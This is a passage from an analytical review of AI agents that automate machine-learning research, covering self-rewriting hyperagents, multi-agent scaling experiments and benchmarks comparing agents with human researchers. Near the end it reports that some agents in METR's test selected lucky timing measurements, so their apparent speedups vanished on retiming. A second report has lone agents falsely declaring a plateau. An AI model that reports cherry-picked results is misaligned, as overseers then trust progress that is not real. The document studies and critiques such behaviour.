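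This variation also undermines the claim that the playbook improves results. Without the playbook, AlphaLab scored 0.994, which Hogan and colleagues count as 2.5% worse than the full system. But 0.994 is exactly the average of the full system's five runs, so the test gives no evidence of a benefit. Removing the initial research phase gave a score of 1.091, well outside the range of those five runs, so that phase probably does matter.

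The choice of language model made a bigger difference than either. With Claude Opus 4.6, AlphaLab reached 0.758, another 22% below the best score in its main GPT-5.2 run. The smaller GPT-5.1-mini could not write the scoring formula correctly, and all 33 of its experiments were worthless.

The best evidence for the full system comes from traffic forecasting, where the task was to predict how busy the roads would be at 862 sensors in the San Francisco area over the next 24 hours. Almost any trained model should beat the crude forecast of repeating last week's value, but the simple loop barely did. With GPT-5.2, AlphaLab's error was about 21% lower than the loop's. The loop got stuck improving a poor first choice of model, while AlphaLab tried several published designs. Hogan and colleagues attribute AlphaLab's lead over the published figures to better tuning and don't claim a new kind of model.

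### Agents that search over their own code

In these experiments, people designed the search procedure, and the agents used it to look for better designs and training recipes. In the talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's Richard Socher (2026) distinguishes systems that truly improve themselves from short autoresearch runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an early attempt at a self-improving system. It is a coding agent that runs an evolutionary search over its own code, testing variants on programming tasks and keeping an archive of successful ones. The search changes the program around the language model, such as its tools and the instructions it gives the model, but not the model itself.

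Self-improvement works for programming because an agent that gets better at writing code also gets better at rewriting itself. Getting better at reviewing papers, for example, doesn't have this effect. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero outside programming unless people adjusted it by hand. Researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions therefore combined two parts in one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The first part does the task, and the second rewrites the whole program, including itself.

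On a coding benchmark, the hyperagent's score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, about level with the original Darwin Gödel Machine. On predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, its score rose from 0 to 0.710. An existing system scored 0.630, which is a more useful comparison than the starting score of zero, since a system that starts there has many easy repairs to make. On writing the reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Progress mostly stopped when the researchers either froze the rewriting part or removed the archive.

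The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the transferred hyperagents produced agents that gained 0.630, while hyperagents without earlier training and agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing. This is good evidence that something general carried over, such as the code the hyperagents wrote to track their results and remember past lessons. When the researchers ran the process over several rounds, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

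People still supplied the tasks, the scorers and the outer loop, so this is not open-ended self-improvement in Chen, Wang and Qu's sense. In early trials, the hyperagent could change the rule for choosing which variants to build on. Its rules did better than random choice but worse than rules carefully designed by people.

### Designs for physical objects

Physical designs add another stand-in, a simulation that only approximates the object. Engineers at Duke University tested agents on metamaterials, synthetic materials that get their properties from many small engineered features. Designing one means finding features that produce a desired response to electromagnetic waves, and the number of candidates is unlimited.

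The laboratory already had a method for designing materials with a desired response. It trained a neural network on tens of thousands of simulated examples to predict a material's response from its features, then started from random designs and worked backwards through the network towards the desired response. In the new system, one agent organised the data, a second wrote the network's code, a third checked the work and a fourth ran the backward search. A manager agent coordinated them, and the system could detect when it needed more simulated data.

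Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *“Virtual Scientists” Could Soon Unlock New Frontiers of Research* (2025) reports that, over thousands of trials, the agents did worse on average than the laboratory's earlier PhD students, but their best designs came very close. An engineer needs only one good design, so the best result matters more than the average. The agents followed a method the laboratory had already developed for these problems, so the experiment shows that they can carry out a known procedure but doesn't test whether they could have invented one.

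In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on real robots. The researchers, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight stations with two robot arms each. Robot experiments can't run unattended overnight unless something judges each attempt and puts the objects back. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, and a coding agent used these to write a program that scored attempts. For inserting a pin into a hole, the scorer combined the camera image, the height of the gripper and the force on it. Agents also wrote the routines that reset the objects, and people assessed the result. The scorer and the reset routines then stayed fixed while the agents looked for better ways to control the robot.

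With up to eight retries allowed, the agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. The attempts aren't independent, because the robot can respond to its last failure, but if they were, a success rate of only about 40% per attempt would be enough to reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovering from mistakes is part of the skill. The automatic reset also puts the robot at the start of the hardest step, for instance with the pin already above the hole, so the 99% figure mostly measures success at that step.

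The block-pushing task shows that success in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. Three coding agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, all solved the task in simulation. Two of them failed on the real robot, where there was friction and the hardware differed slightly between stations.

Adding robots sped up the work, but less than proportionally. Going from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, cut the time for block-pushing from about five hours to two, and the time for pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Token use rose faster than the number of robots because the agents spent more time reading one another's work. Each robot was also idle more of the time.

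### From small models to large ones

Block-pushing could be tested on a real robot. The equivalent test for a training recipe is training a large model, and little evidence has been published at that scale.

Karpathy ran one of the few direct tests of whether improvements found on a small model carry over to a larger one. According to the blog VibeCodeHQ, he left autoresearch working on a 12-layer model for about 48 hours, and it found about 20 changes that reduced the loss. All of them also helped a 24-layer model, and their benefits added up. The newsletter Latent Space reports the same number of changes. In nanochat, a deeper model is also wider, so the 24-layer model has roughly eight times as many weights. If the gains had come only from chance or from quirks of the small model, most of them should have disappeared in the larger one.

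Karpathy also keeps a leaderboard of how long nanochat takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. RepoPilot lists changes from autoresearch among the recent entries, with a best time of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026. The leaderboard is a better test than five minutes of training because it measures a full training run with a practical goal. Other entries from the same period changed the dataset and the precision of the arithmetic, so the final time does not show how much autoresearch contributed.

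A 24-layer nanochat model is still probably hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial models, and success at two nearby sizes doesn't establish a trend. For example, a change might save 20% of the compute on a small model, with the saving halving each time the model becomes ten times larger. It would then save about 11% on a model eight times the size, which would look like successful transfer, but only 2.5% on a model a thousand times the size. Researchers need to test at several sizes, far enough apart to show whether the saving is shrinking.

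Recursive's training recipe still worked after the switch from the H100 to the B200 chip. The training budget was five minutes on both, so the result is little evidence of how well the recipe would work on larger models.

Some of AlphaLab's findings were specific to its stand-in, a model of under 100 million weights with 20 minutes to train. Its agents preferred wide models with few layers, partly because these processed more text in the time allowed. Their advice on optimisers was inconsistent even at this one size. In tests by Opus 4.6, the optimiser Muon did 5% to 12% worse than the standard AdamW, yet the best recipe from Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined the two. GPT-5.2 recommended switching off PyTorch's compiler because compiling took up too much of the 20 minutes. In a run lasting several weeks, compile time would hardly matter, and switching the compiler off would probably make training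 slower.

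## Experiments comparing many agents with one

ENPIRE's eight robots finished sooner than one robot did, but they used eight agents and many more tokens. Much of the evidence for multi-agent systems has this flaw. A group usually beats a lone agent but also usually costs more, so the lone agent might have done as well with the same budget. A fairer experiment would keep the budget fixed and vary the number of agents.

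Researchers set budgets in different units, such as agent-hours or tokens, and the choice can favour one design over another. A worker waiting for instructions uses agent-hours but no tokens. An agent in a team reads other agents' notes, so it may use more tokens in an hour than an agent working alone.

### Ten teams of ten

Wang and colleagues fixed the number of agents and the time each one had. Their 12 tasks included writing GPU kernels, filling gaps in formal proofs, locating a source of groundwater pollution and designing a stiff beam. Each agent used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, and ran for 12 hours, or six on a task that involved exploiting a web browser. For each task, the researchers ran about 100 agents in isolation and ten flat teams of ten, whose members shared a forum.

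The table shows six of the tasks, each with its own scale. Higher is better on all of them.

| Task | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 (average) | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Graph classification | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Pollution source | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Linear-attention kernel | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
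| Ad placement | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Single-kernel decoding | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

Ten teams of ten agents outscored 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and the average gain across all 12 was 27%. More than half of that average comes from the formal proof task, where the teams scored nearly three times as high as the separate agents. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was about 12%.

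The comparison also rests on only ten or eleven team runs per task. To estimate the expected best of N runs, Wang and colleagues took every possible group of N from their results and averaged the groups' top scores. For five runs that score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best of two is 7.1. When N equals the total number of runs, there is only one group, so the estimate is the highest score. One lucky team could therefore change the last column considerably. The budgets were also not quite equal, because an agent in a team used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens as a separate one, depending on the task.

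Ten teams of ten agents beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks the researchers tried, by 8% to 30%. The single team also scored lower with 100 agents than with 64 on every task. On two tasks, the team of 100 scored below the best of 100 separate agents.

Each of these sizes had only one or two runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. The forum may also have contributed to the decline, because its index showed the largest teams only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while members of small teams could see everything. Ten is also not always the best size. On graph classification, two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100, while the best of twenty teams of five scored 77.6, worse than separate agents.

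In another test, managed teams of ten did worse than flat teams and separate agents at every budget on three tasks. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, lower than the average flat team. Workers did nothing until the manager assigned them work, and any discovery had to pass through the manager before another worker could use it.

### Why several small teams beat one large one

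A short calculation explains most of these results. Suppose the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each score is then μ + σZ, where Z is standard normal, so the expected best score of N attempts is μ + σa, where a is the expected maximum of N standard normal values.

For large N, a is roughly √(2 ln N). The largest of N values is usually near the level that one value in N exceeds. The chance that a value exceeds u shrinks roughly as e^(−u²/2), and setting this equal to 1/N gives u = √(2 ln N).

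A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams of k agents. If the scores of whole teams have mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the expected best is about

μₖ + σₖ √(2 ln(B/k)).

When k = 1, the agents work separately, which gives the most draws, but each draw has a low mean. When k = B, there is only one team, so the logarithm is zero and only the mean remains. A large team's score may vary widely from run to run, but with a single run there is no way to benefit from that variation by picking the best result.

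The approximation is too high for small N, giving 2.15 for ten draws instead of the exact 1.54, so a worked example needs exact values. On graph classification, a single agent averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8) and a team of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5).

- Best of 100 agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 81.7
- Best of ten teams: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.1

Wang and colleagues measured a gain of about 17%, compared with the predicted 12.7%. The prediction for separate agents was almost exact, but the teams did better than predicted.

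In the example, grouping agents into teams also leaves fewer results to choose from. Picking the best of 100 agents adds 29.6 points to the average agent's score, while picking the best of ten teams adds only 13.1 to the average team's. Teams therefore need a mean more than 16.5 points higher to come out ahead, and theirs was 26.9 higher. The required lead shrinks as the budget grows. If agents' and teams' scores have the same standard deviation, σ, teams of ten need a mean 1.30σ higher than single agents at a budget of 20 agents, 0.97σ higher at 100 and 0.73σ higher at 1,000.

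The model predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks, mostly because real scores aren't normally distributed. In the ad placement task, many failed runs raised the standard deviation to 17.9. The formula assumes that scores spread as far above the mean as below it, so it predicts 62.0 + 17.9 × 2.51 ≈ 107 for the best of 100 agents. The maximum possible score is 100, and the measured figure was 77.3. In the linear-attention kernel task, the scores of separate agents clustered just below 12. The formula doesn't account for this ceiling, so it predicted that teams would improve the score by 0.8%, but the measured gain was 39.8%.

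It also takes the mean and standard deviation for each team size as given, so it can't predict that a team of 100 will do worse than a team of 64, or which size will be best, until someone has run a few teams of each size.

### Dividing a budget between agents and hours

A budget can go toward more agents or more time for each agent. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) measured both options with an evolutionary system from Meta that enters past Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Each agent has its own GPU, builds on a shared population of earlier programs, and can't see the answers used for scoring. The score is the system's percentile rank on the human leaderboard, averaged over 30 competitions, where 100 means first place in every competition.

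At equal GPU-hours, more agents scored higher. Eight agents scored 59.9 after three hours, while one agent scored 56.8 after 24 hours. The gap widened to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours.

After 72 hours, a single agent scored 63.5, eight agents that shared a population of programs scored 76.0, and eight agents that never used earlier programs scored 65.2. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel agents need shared state. But the agents that scored 65.2 started from scratch after every submission, so they couldn't build on their own work either. Eight separate evolutionary searches, with the best result kept at the end, would have been a better test of sharing.

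How the work was scored mattered as much as the number of agents. When the eight agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores, they reached 56.8 after 24 hours, the same as one agent with the hidden scorer, and did not improve over the next two days.

The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs with one, two, four and eight agents. For N agents working t hours, the percentile rank is

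P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1).

For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the fit gave α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. These values reproduce the measured scores when the logarithms are to base 10. For example, for one agent working for 72 hours, the formula gives g ≈ 0.973 × 2.28 × 0.77 ≈ 1.70 and P ≈ 63, close to the measured 63.5.

For a fixed budget of C GPU-hours, g is largest when γt = βN, so the best number of agents is √(γC/β). If the budget doubles, the best number of agents and the best running time each increase by a factor of about 1.4. For 576 GPU-hours, the formula gives an optimum of 18 agents running for 32 hours. Their predicted score is only about half a point higher than that of eight agents running for 72 hours, so the exact split hardly matters near the optimum.

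Much of the optimism in the law's predictions comes from its form, in which the score rises with every added agent and approaches 100. No choice of α, β and γ could produce a decline like the one Wang and colleagues saw between 64 and 100 agents. Eight agents is also a small range to extrapolate from.

The law held only partly for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hambardzumyan and colleagues kept β, refitted the other two values on runs with one and two agents, and predicted the results for eight agents with a typical error of 3.6 points. With the new values, the formula gives scores of about 62 after three hours and 87 after 72 hours, but the system scored 71.7 and 83.1. The formula did not predict that the system would level off after improving quickly.

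### Agents that stop trying

Extra hours help little if an agent stops making progress. In the graph classification runs by Wang and colleagues, the average agent scored 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why agents stall.

The experiment compared three set-ups with the same budget, $20 or $40 a run depending on the task. The first was a single agent in one long session, the second was four agents working separately, and the third was a team of four agents that could see one another's programs and scores. Three times during each run, the team's agents lost their conversations and all earlier programs except the team's best one, from which they restarted. All the agents used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives averages over three runs.

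| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team that forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest, thousands of points (higher is better) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Kernel for a simulated chip, clock cycles (lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Grid puzzle, score (higher is better) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Training a small language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

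The lone agents often gave up. On the simulated chip, they ended 532 of their 763 turns without producing a program, and those turns used two-thirds of the money. In all but one of those turns, the agent said it had reached a plateau. One agent wrote that it had reached "the practical limit" at 1,710 cycles, but it later got down to 1,644, and a team that forgot reached 1,077. In the programming contest, the teams' edits shrank from about 150 lines to 30 before the teams first forgot, and their reasoning per attempt fell to about a quarter of what it had been.

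The team that forgets differs from the four separate agents in both sharing and forgetting, so the table can't show how much each contributes. A second experiment on the programming contest separates their effects better. Tan and colleagues took stalled runs and gave each agent 30 more attempts, either in the same session or after forgetting. Continuing in the same session improved the best score by 1.4% to 1.9%. Forgetting improved it by 4.5% for one agent, 7.0% for four separate agents and 9.2% for a team, and cost little more than half as much because the agents had less history to reread.

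Tan and colleagues infer that forgetting works best in a team, but their evidence is weak. The team's gain had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points over three runs, and the team started from a lower score. It finished at about 1.04 million points on average, slightly behind the separate agents at 1.05 million.

The example of teamwork is more persuasive. In one run on the simulated chip, a team had stalled at 1,201 cycles. After a memory reset, one agent tried a new way of reading data, which raised the count to 1,409. Its second attempt matched the old result. It then borrowed a small trick from a teammate's program and reached 1,136. An agent deep in a long session would probably not have made such a large change, and without the teammate's trick, this agent might have abandoned the new approach.

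A single agent can stall during a long session, which complicates every comparison between such an agent and a group. Four agents start with four empty histories, so part of their advantage may come from the fresh starts. A single agent that occasionally restarts from its best program is a stronger baseline and is inexpensive to run, but few studies include it.

### Managers and roles

Zhang and colleagues built a stateless system in which every agent forgets after each piece of work. The system also has a manager, which helped. The researchers tested it on the same simulated-chip kernel, a task Anthropic once set for job applicants, with GPT-5.5 and a billion tokens per run. It averaged 1,112 cycles over three runs. SwarmResearch, whose manager keeps one long conversation and does not assign specific ideas, averaged 1,276. CORAL, a system of agents that choose their own experiments and share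 a memory, averaged 1,350. In one CORAL run on a GPU kernel, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens, and the agents made no tool calls in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions.

These systems differ in many ways, so Zhang and colleagues also removed the manager's assignments from their own system and continued running it from the same saved state. Removing the assignments reduced progress over the next 100 million tokens in all four comparisons, by 10% to 84%. Without assignments, workers repeatedly built the same feature. The manager used at most 0.51% of the tokens in the runs they analysed.

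This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but their manager handled each report as it came in, while its workers waited. In the stateless system, the manager plans once per round, and each worker then makes several attempts at its assignment. Wang and colleagues also fixed the number of hours, so waiting used up part of the budget, while Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of tokens, which waiting doesn't use. GPT-5.5 may also be a better manager than a 27-billion-weight model.

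A manager isn't essential even on the simulated chip. Tan and colleagues' flat teams, which had no manager, averaged 1,097 cycles there at $40 a run. A billion-token run would cost roughly $1,100 at the token prices Zhang and colleagues list. The models and set-ups differ, but the flat teams' result suggests that much of the improvement came from the fresh starts.

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of workers under the manager but kept the total number of tokens the same. The last four columns give scores for three ports and a compiler, and higher scores are better.

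| Workers | Kernel, cycles (lower is better) | Kernel, hours | Dart to Haskell | Git to Zig | libexpat to assembly | Lua compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,109 | 98.1 | 14.8 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 1,112 | 39.0 | 45.2 | 28.8 | 31.3 | 96.2 |
| 7 | 1,113 | 18.3 | 18.1 | 29.0 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 15 | 1,107 | 14.8 | 38.1 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 89.6 |

On the kernel, 15 workers matched the quality of one worker's result in less than a sixth of the time. On the ports, the best number of workers varied, and the Dart scores fluctuate so much that luck probably explains some of the pattern. Most of these figures come from a single run.

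The kernel results were quite different after a quarter of the budget, when one worker had reached 1,151 cycles and seven workers had reached only 1,488. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that adding workers made the result worse.

Fixed roles are a less resource-intensive way to stop agents from duplicating work. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements of four agents writing GPU kernels: separate agents, agents that shared findings, and agents that shared findings and had specialised roles. It tested each arrangement with two OpenAI models on four kernels, and in seven of the eight cases every arrangement produced a working kernel. Sharing findings without roles produced faster kernels than separate agents in five of those seven cases. In the other two, both with the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the kernels were 31% and 13% slower. Sharing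 findings with roles produced the fastest kernel in all seven.

Zhou and colleagues did not repeat any runs, and some of the differences are only 1% or 2%. Still, if the three arrangements were equally good, one chosen in advance would come first in all seven cases about once in 2,200 tries. It's less clear that diversity caused the improvement. Each role in this system comes with its own background knowledge and procedures, so the diverse team may have done better because its agents knew more. The paper's other headline result, a 37% higher average kernel speedup than OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra, did not come from an equal-budget comparison, since each agent in the team had as much time as Codex had in total.

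In *KERNELARC*, Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) also gave kernel-writing agents different starting strategies, such as merging operations or using lower-precision numbers. The agents shared only short conclusions about what worked and what failed. On one kernel that had to handle 16 input shapes, a single agent's search stalled at a score of 0.441, while the multi-agent system reached 0.546.

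One agent did well on a narrower job, beating NVIDIA's library by 3.2% after eight hours on one size of matrix multiplication with a detailed playbook written by people. The 16-shape kernel benefits from a broader search because different shapes may need different methods. JustGoal's lone agent had trouble with this when it had to cover every shape in one session.

### When extra agents help

Extra agents help most when they can combine partial results. In the formal proofs, when one agent fills a gap, its teammates can copy the result, and the score counts the gaps filled. In single-kernel decoding, by contrast, an agent must fit a whole step of a model into one GPU program. Most attempts scored zero, and a working version took several hours to appear, so the agents had little to share. Separate agents did better on this task because they had ten times as many independent chances.

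Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of agent architectures shows the widest range of effects. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, a managed team did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the ones before, all the multi-agent designs did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Because these tests had no scorer to pick the best attempt, the losses don't show that teams would fail at writing a kernel or a proof, where a bad contribution wastes only the compute spent on it.

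Teams add less when a single agent is already strong. Kim and colleagues found that coordination helped little or did harm once one agent could score above about 45%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated eight of their tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B. Teams kept a clear lead on only two tasks, and their lead on a third shrank from 11% to 2% as the budget grew. On the formal proofs, where Qwen teams had nearly tripled the score, separate DeepSeek agents scored about one point higher than teams at every budget. The 27% average is therefore partly due to testing a weak model on hard tasks.

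Weaker teams can still be good value. Qwen teams did better than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks for the same price. On graph classification, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent averaged 83.0, and the best of five scored only 84.6 because the agent's results varied little. Three Qwen teams reached 86.9 at about the same total price as the five agents.

Copying explains why a team can be too large. In one pollution run with nine agents, six of the other eight resubmitted a teammate's new best answer within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good result quickly, but nine agents may end up refining one idea. Splitting agents into separate teams limits this problem, since agents can copy only from their own team. Zhou and colleagues limit it with a rule that an agent's unsolved problem may go to at most one other agent until there is new evidence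 about it.

Agents can't always avoid duplication by announcing their plans. In two of the pollution runs, Wang and colleagues matched each announcement to the later submissions. In 43% of cases, the agent had claimed an untried setting and tested it within two minutes. In about a third, a teammate had tried that setting a few minutes earlier.

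## Tests of agents against human researchers

A team of agents can beat a single agent and still do worse than a skilled person. Comparisons with people also need a fixed budget because, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agents have tended to outperform people on small budgets and fall behind on large ones. In RE-Bench (2024), an early METR test, Wijk and colleagues had 61 experts make 71 attempts at seven machine-learning engineering tasks, with eight hours for each attempt. The experts scored above zero in 82% of attempts but matched the researchers' own strong solutions in only 24%. An agent that beats a typical eight-hour attempt may therefore fall well short of what an expert could do with more time.

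Recruiting experts is expensive, so most newer tests compare agents with existing human work, such as a released model, a published algorithm or a contest record. Nearly all of them test one agent at a time.

### Post-training a model

A newly trained language model, or base model, can continue a text but is often bad at following instructions. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant through further training on examples and feedback. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train a small model for one benchmark. The agent had internet access but no starter code or training data. The researchers used seven benchmarks and four base models with up to about 4 billion weights. For the human comparison, they used the version of each model that its developer had post-trained and released.

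The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models. The table gives the agent's scores in percent, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Base model with examples in the prompt | Post-trained by Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
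| Python programming | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |

The first column shows the base models with no training but a few worked examples in the prompt, which raise their average from 7.5% to 18.1%. Opus 4.6 clearly beat this only on function calling, where the model has to turn a request into a correctly formed command with the exact arguments. Ten hours of training often achieved no more than a better prompt would have, though the comparison is a little unfair to the agent because its models had no examples in their prompts on most benchmarks.

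Function calling also produced the best-known result. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scores 67%. The same agent averaged only 30.8% on this benchmark across the four base models. On SmolLM3-3B, an agent reached 91%, against 84% for the official version. This win is more impressive because Hugging Face had trained its model for tool use, whereas Google was building a general assistant. Rank and colleagues also note that official models have to do many things well, while the agent had a single target. But the developers had an advantage too, since they typically spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training.

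In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 first used about 203,000 examples to train Gemma-3-4B to write Python. The training timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38% complete. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained on 30,000 examples and reached a final score of 37.3%. A short timing test at the start would have saved more than half of its time budget.

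Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* (2026), which gives a single agent four long projects, tests newer models on a harder version of this task. Vals converts the results to a common scale, but this gives small gains disproportionately high scores. On post-training, GPT-6 Astra improved accuracy by 0.08 percentage points and scored 0.08, while Claude Opus 5.5 improved it by 9 points and scored 0.35. The table therefore keeps the original units.

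| Project | Budget | Start | Reference | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia, bits per byte (lower is better) | 24 hours, one H100 | 2.92 | 1.244, a specialised compressor | 1.251 |
| Train a small language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 24 hours, one H100 | 1.370 | 0.850, a model published in 2019 | 0.823 |
| Improve an AI judge of web apps, % agreement with people | 12 hours, no GPU | 50 | 93.6, the best agreement between two people | 81.5 |
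| Post-train a model for financial questions, % correct | 30 hours, 16 GPUs | 35.4 | 59.4, another company's AI model | 44.5 |

In the post-training project, agents worked on a model with 35 billion parameters. They had 27 sample questions and $100 to spend on calls to other models. Of the 27 agents, 7 improved the model, 2 left its score unchanged and 18 made it worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated 242 scripted examples to make 2,500 and chose its final version using simulated tool calls. The model's accuracy fell to 3.5%.

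Claude Opus 5 first found that the model left out a required argument in about 84% of its early calls to a retrieval tool, so it generated training examples for that mistake. The error rate fell to 35% in a first check, and accuracy rose to 42.2%. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two versions but rejected both because better tool use had not produced better answers. It submitted the original weights with improved instructions and scored 40.0%, so here too a better prompt achieved much of what training did.

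### Changing how a model learns

In both tests, an agent could succeed by finding good data without changing the training method. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve the method itself. It uses frozen copies of ten published research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. A single agent had four hours on one B300 GPU to rewrite the algorithm, guided by a quick approximate measure. The researchers then ran its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent could not run. They ran the original code under the same conditions, so any difference came from the agent's changes.

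A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best value the metric could take scores 1. The mean score over 290 attempts by six AI systems was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the agent made the algorithm worse or produced no usable model.

How far an agent scores below 1 is a poor guide to how it compares with people. For a language model, a score of 1 would mean predicting every word with certainty, which no researcher could achieve. Chi and colleagues did not ask people to attempt the tasks and make no claim about how well people would have done.

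Progress was very uneven. On a supervised training task for code, the best of 29 configurations raised the pass rate from 12.7% to 13.8%. On a puzzle game, several configurations raised the score from 17% to 100%. The original code for the game used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards for its own attempts. The agents noticed that a program could solve the puzzles, so they generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy it. This was sensible, but it works only where a solver already exists, so it doesn't improve reinforcement learning for other tasks.

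Another agent changed a task in a similar way. The original code pruned a model, removing some of its weights, in one pass and did no training. The agent added two rounds of training to make up for the lost weights, which cut perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words the model chooses between) from 53.4 to about 13. Its first attempt had a perplexity of 572. The agent traced this failure to a step that overwrote the first layer's inputs, so the pruning step was reading data meant for the last layer.

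Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 with a classifiable change, 141 changed only the settings of the training run, such as its length, learning rate or choice of final checkpoint. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and their mean score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Without the puzzle game, the means are closer, at 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so some of this gap reflects the quality of the agents. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of submissions that changed how the model learned rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

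The language-model project in the Vals index comes closer to a comparison with human research. Three agents beat the 2019 model with programs that trained for 30 minutes on one H100, while the original took 175 hours on an older chip. But the 2019 researchers used a different evaluation procedure, and the agents could draw on about seven years of later research. Vals AI reports that the leading entries combined known techniques and introduced no new general method. The result shows that agents can assemble and tune modern methods very well, which is a different skill from the one the 2019 researchers needed.

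Agents that ran more experiments did not always get better results. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most other models, while Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and nearly matched the reference. Vals ran each agent only once per project, so small differences in rank are weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also have identical scores and costs on two projects in its tables, which makes it doubtful that these were separate runs.

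### What an improvement costs

An agent that improves on a published result may have spent more than a person would have needed. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, and the person is better value at larger ones.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest in which Recursive also claims a record. To estimate what people's improvements cost, it interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 140 hours on changes that together saved 9.8% of the training time. Combining this with a language model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated about 16 hours of work for each 1% of training time saved, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

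METR then gave single agents up to $10,000 and five days each to speed up a version of the code from March 2026, which trained in about 86 seconds. A person is expected to cut the training time by 1% for every $2,500 spent. An agent's horizon is the amount of spending at which the agent and a person would save the same percentage. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, which corresponds to a saving of about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Both appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR timed their programs again, because they had only selected lucky measurements.

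Spending beyond the horizon brought little further gain. Opus 4.8's final saving was about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work should have saved 4%. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Those portions are worth about $2,250 and $1,250 of human labour, respectively. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by looking at how long each training step took. He rejected changes that depended on the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target. Most of the other changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

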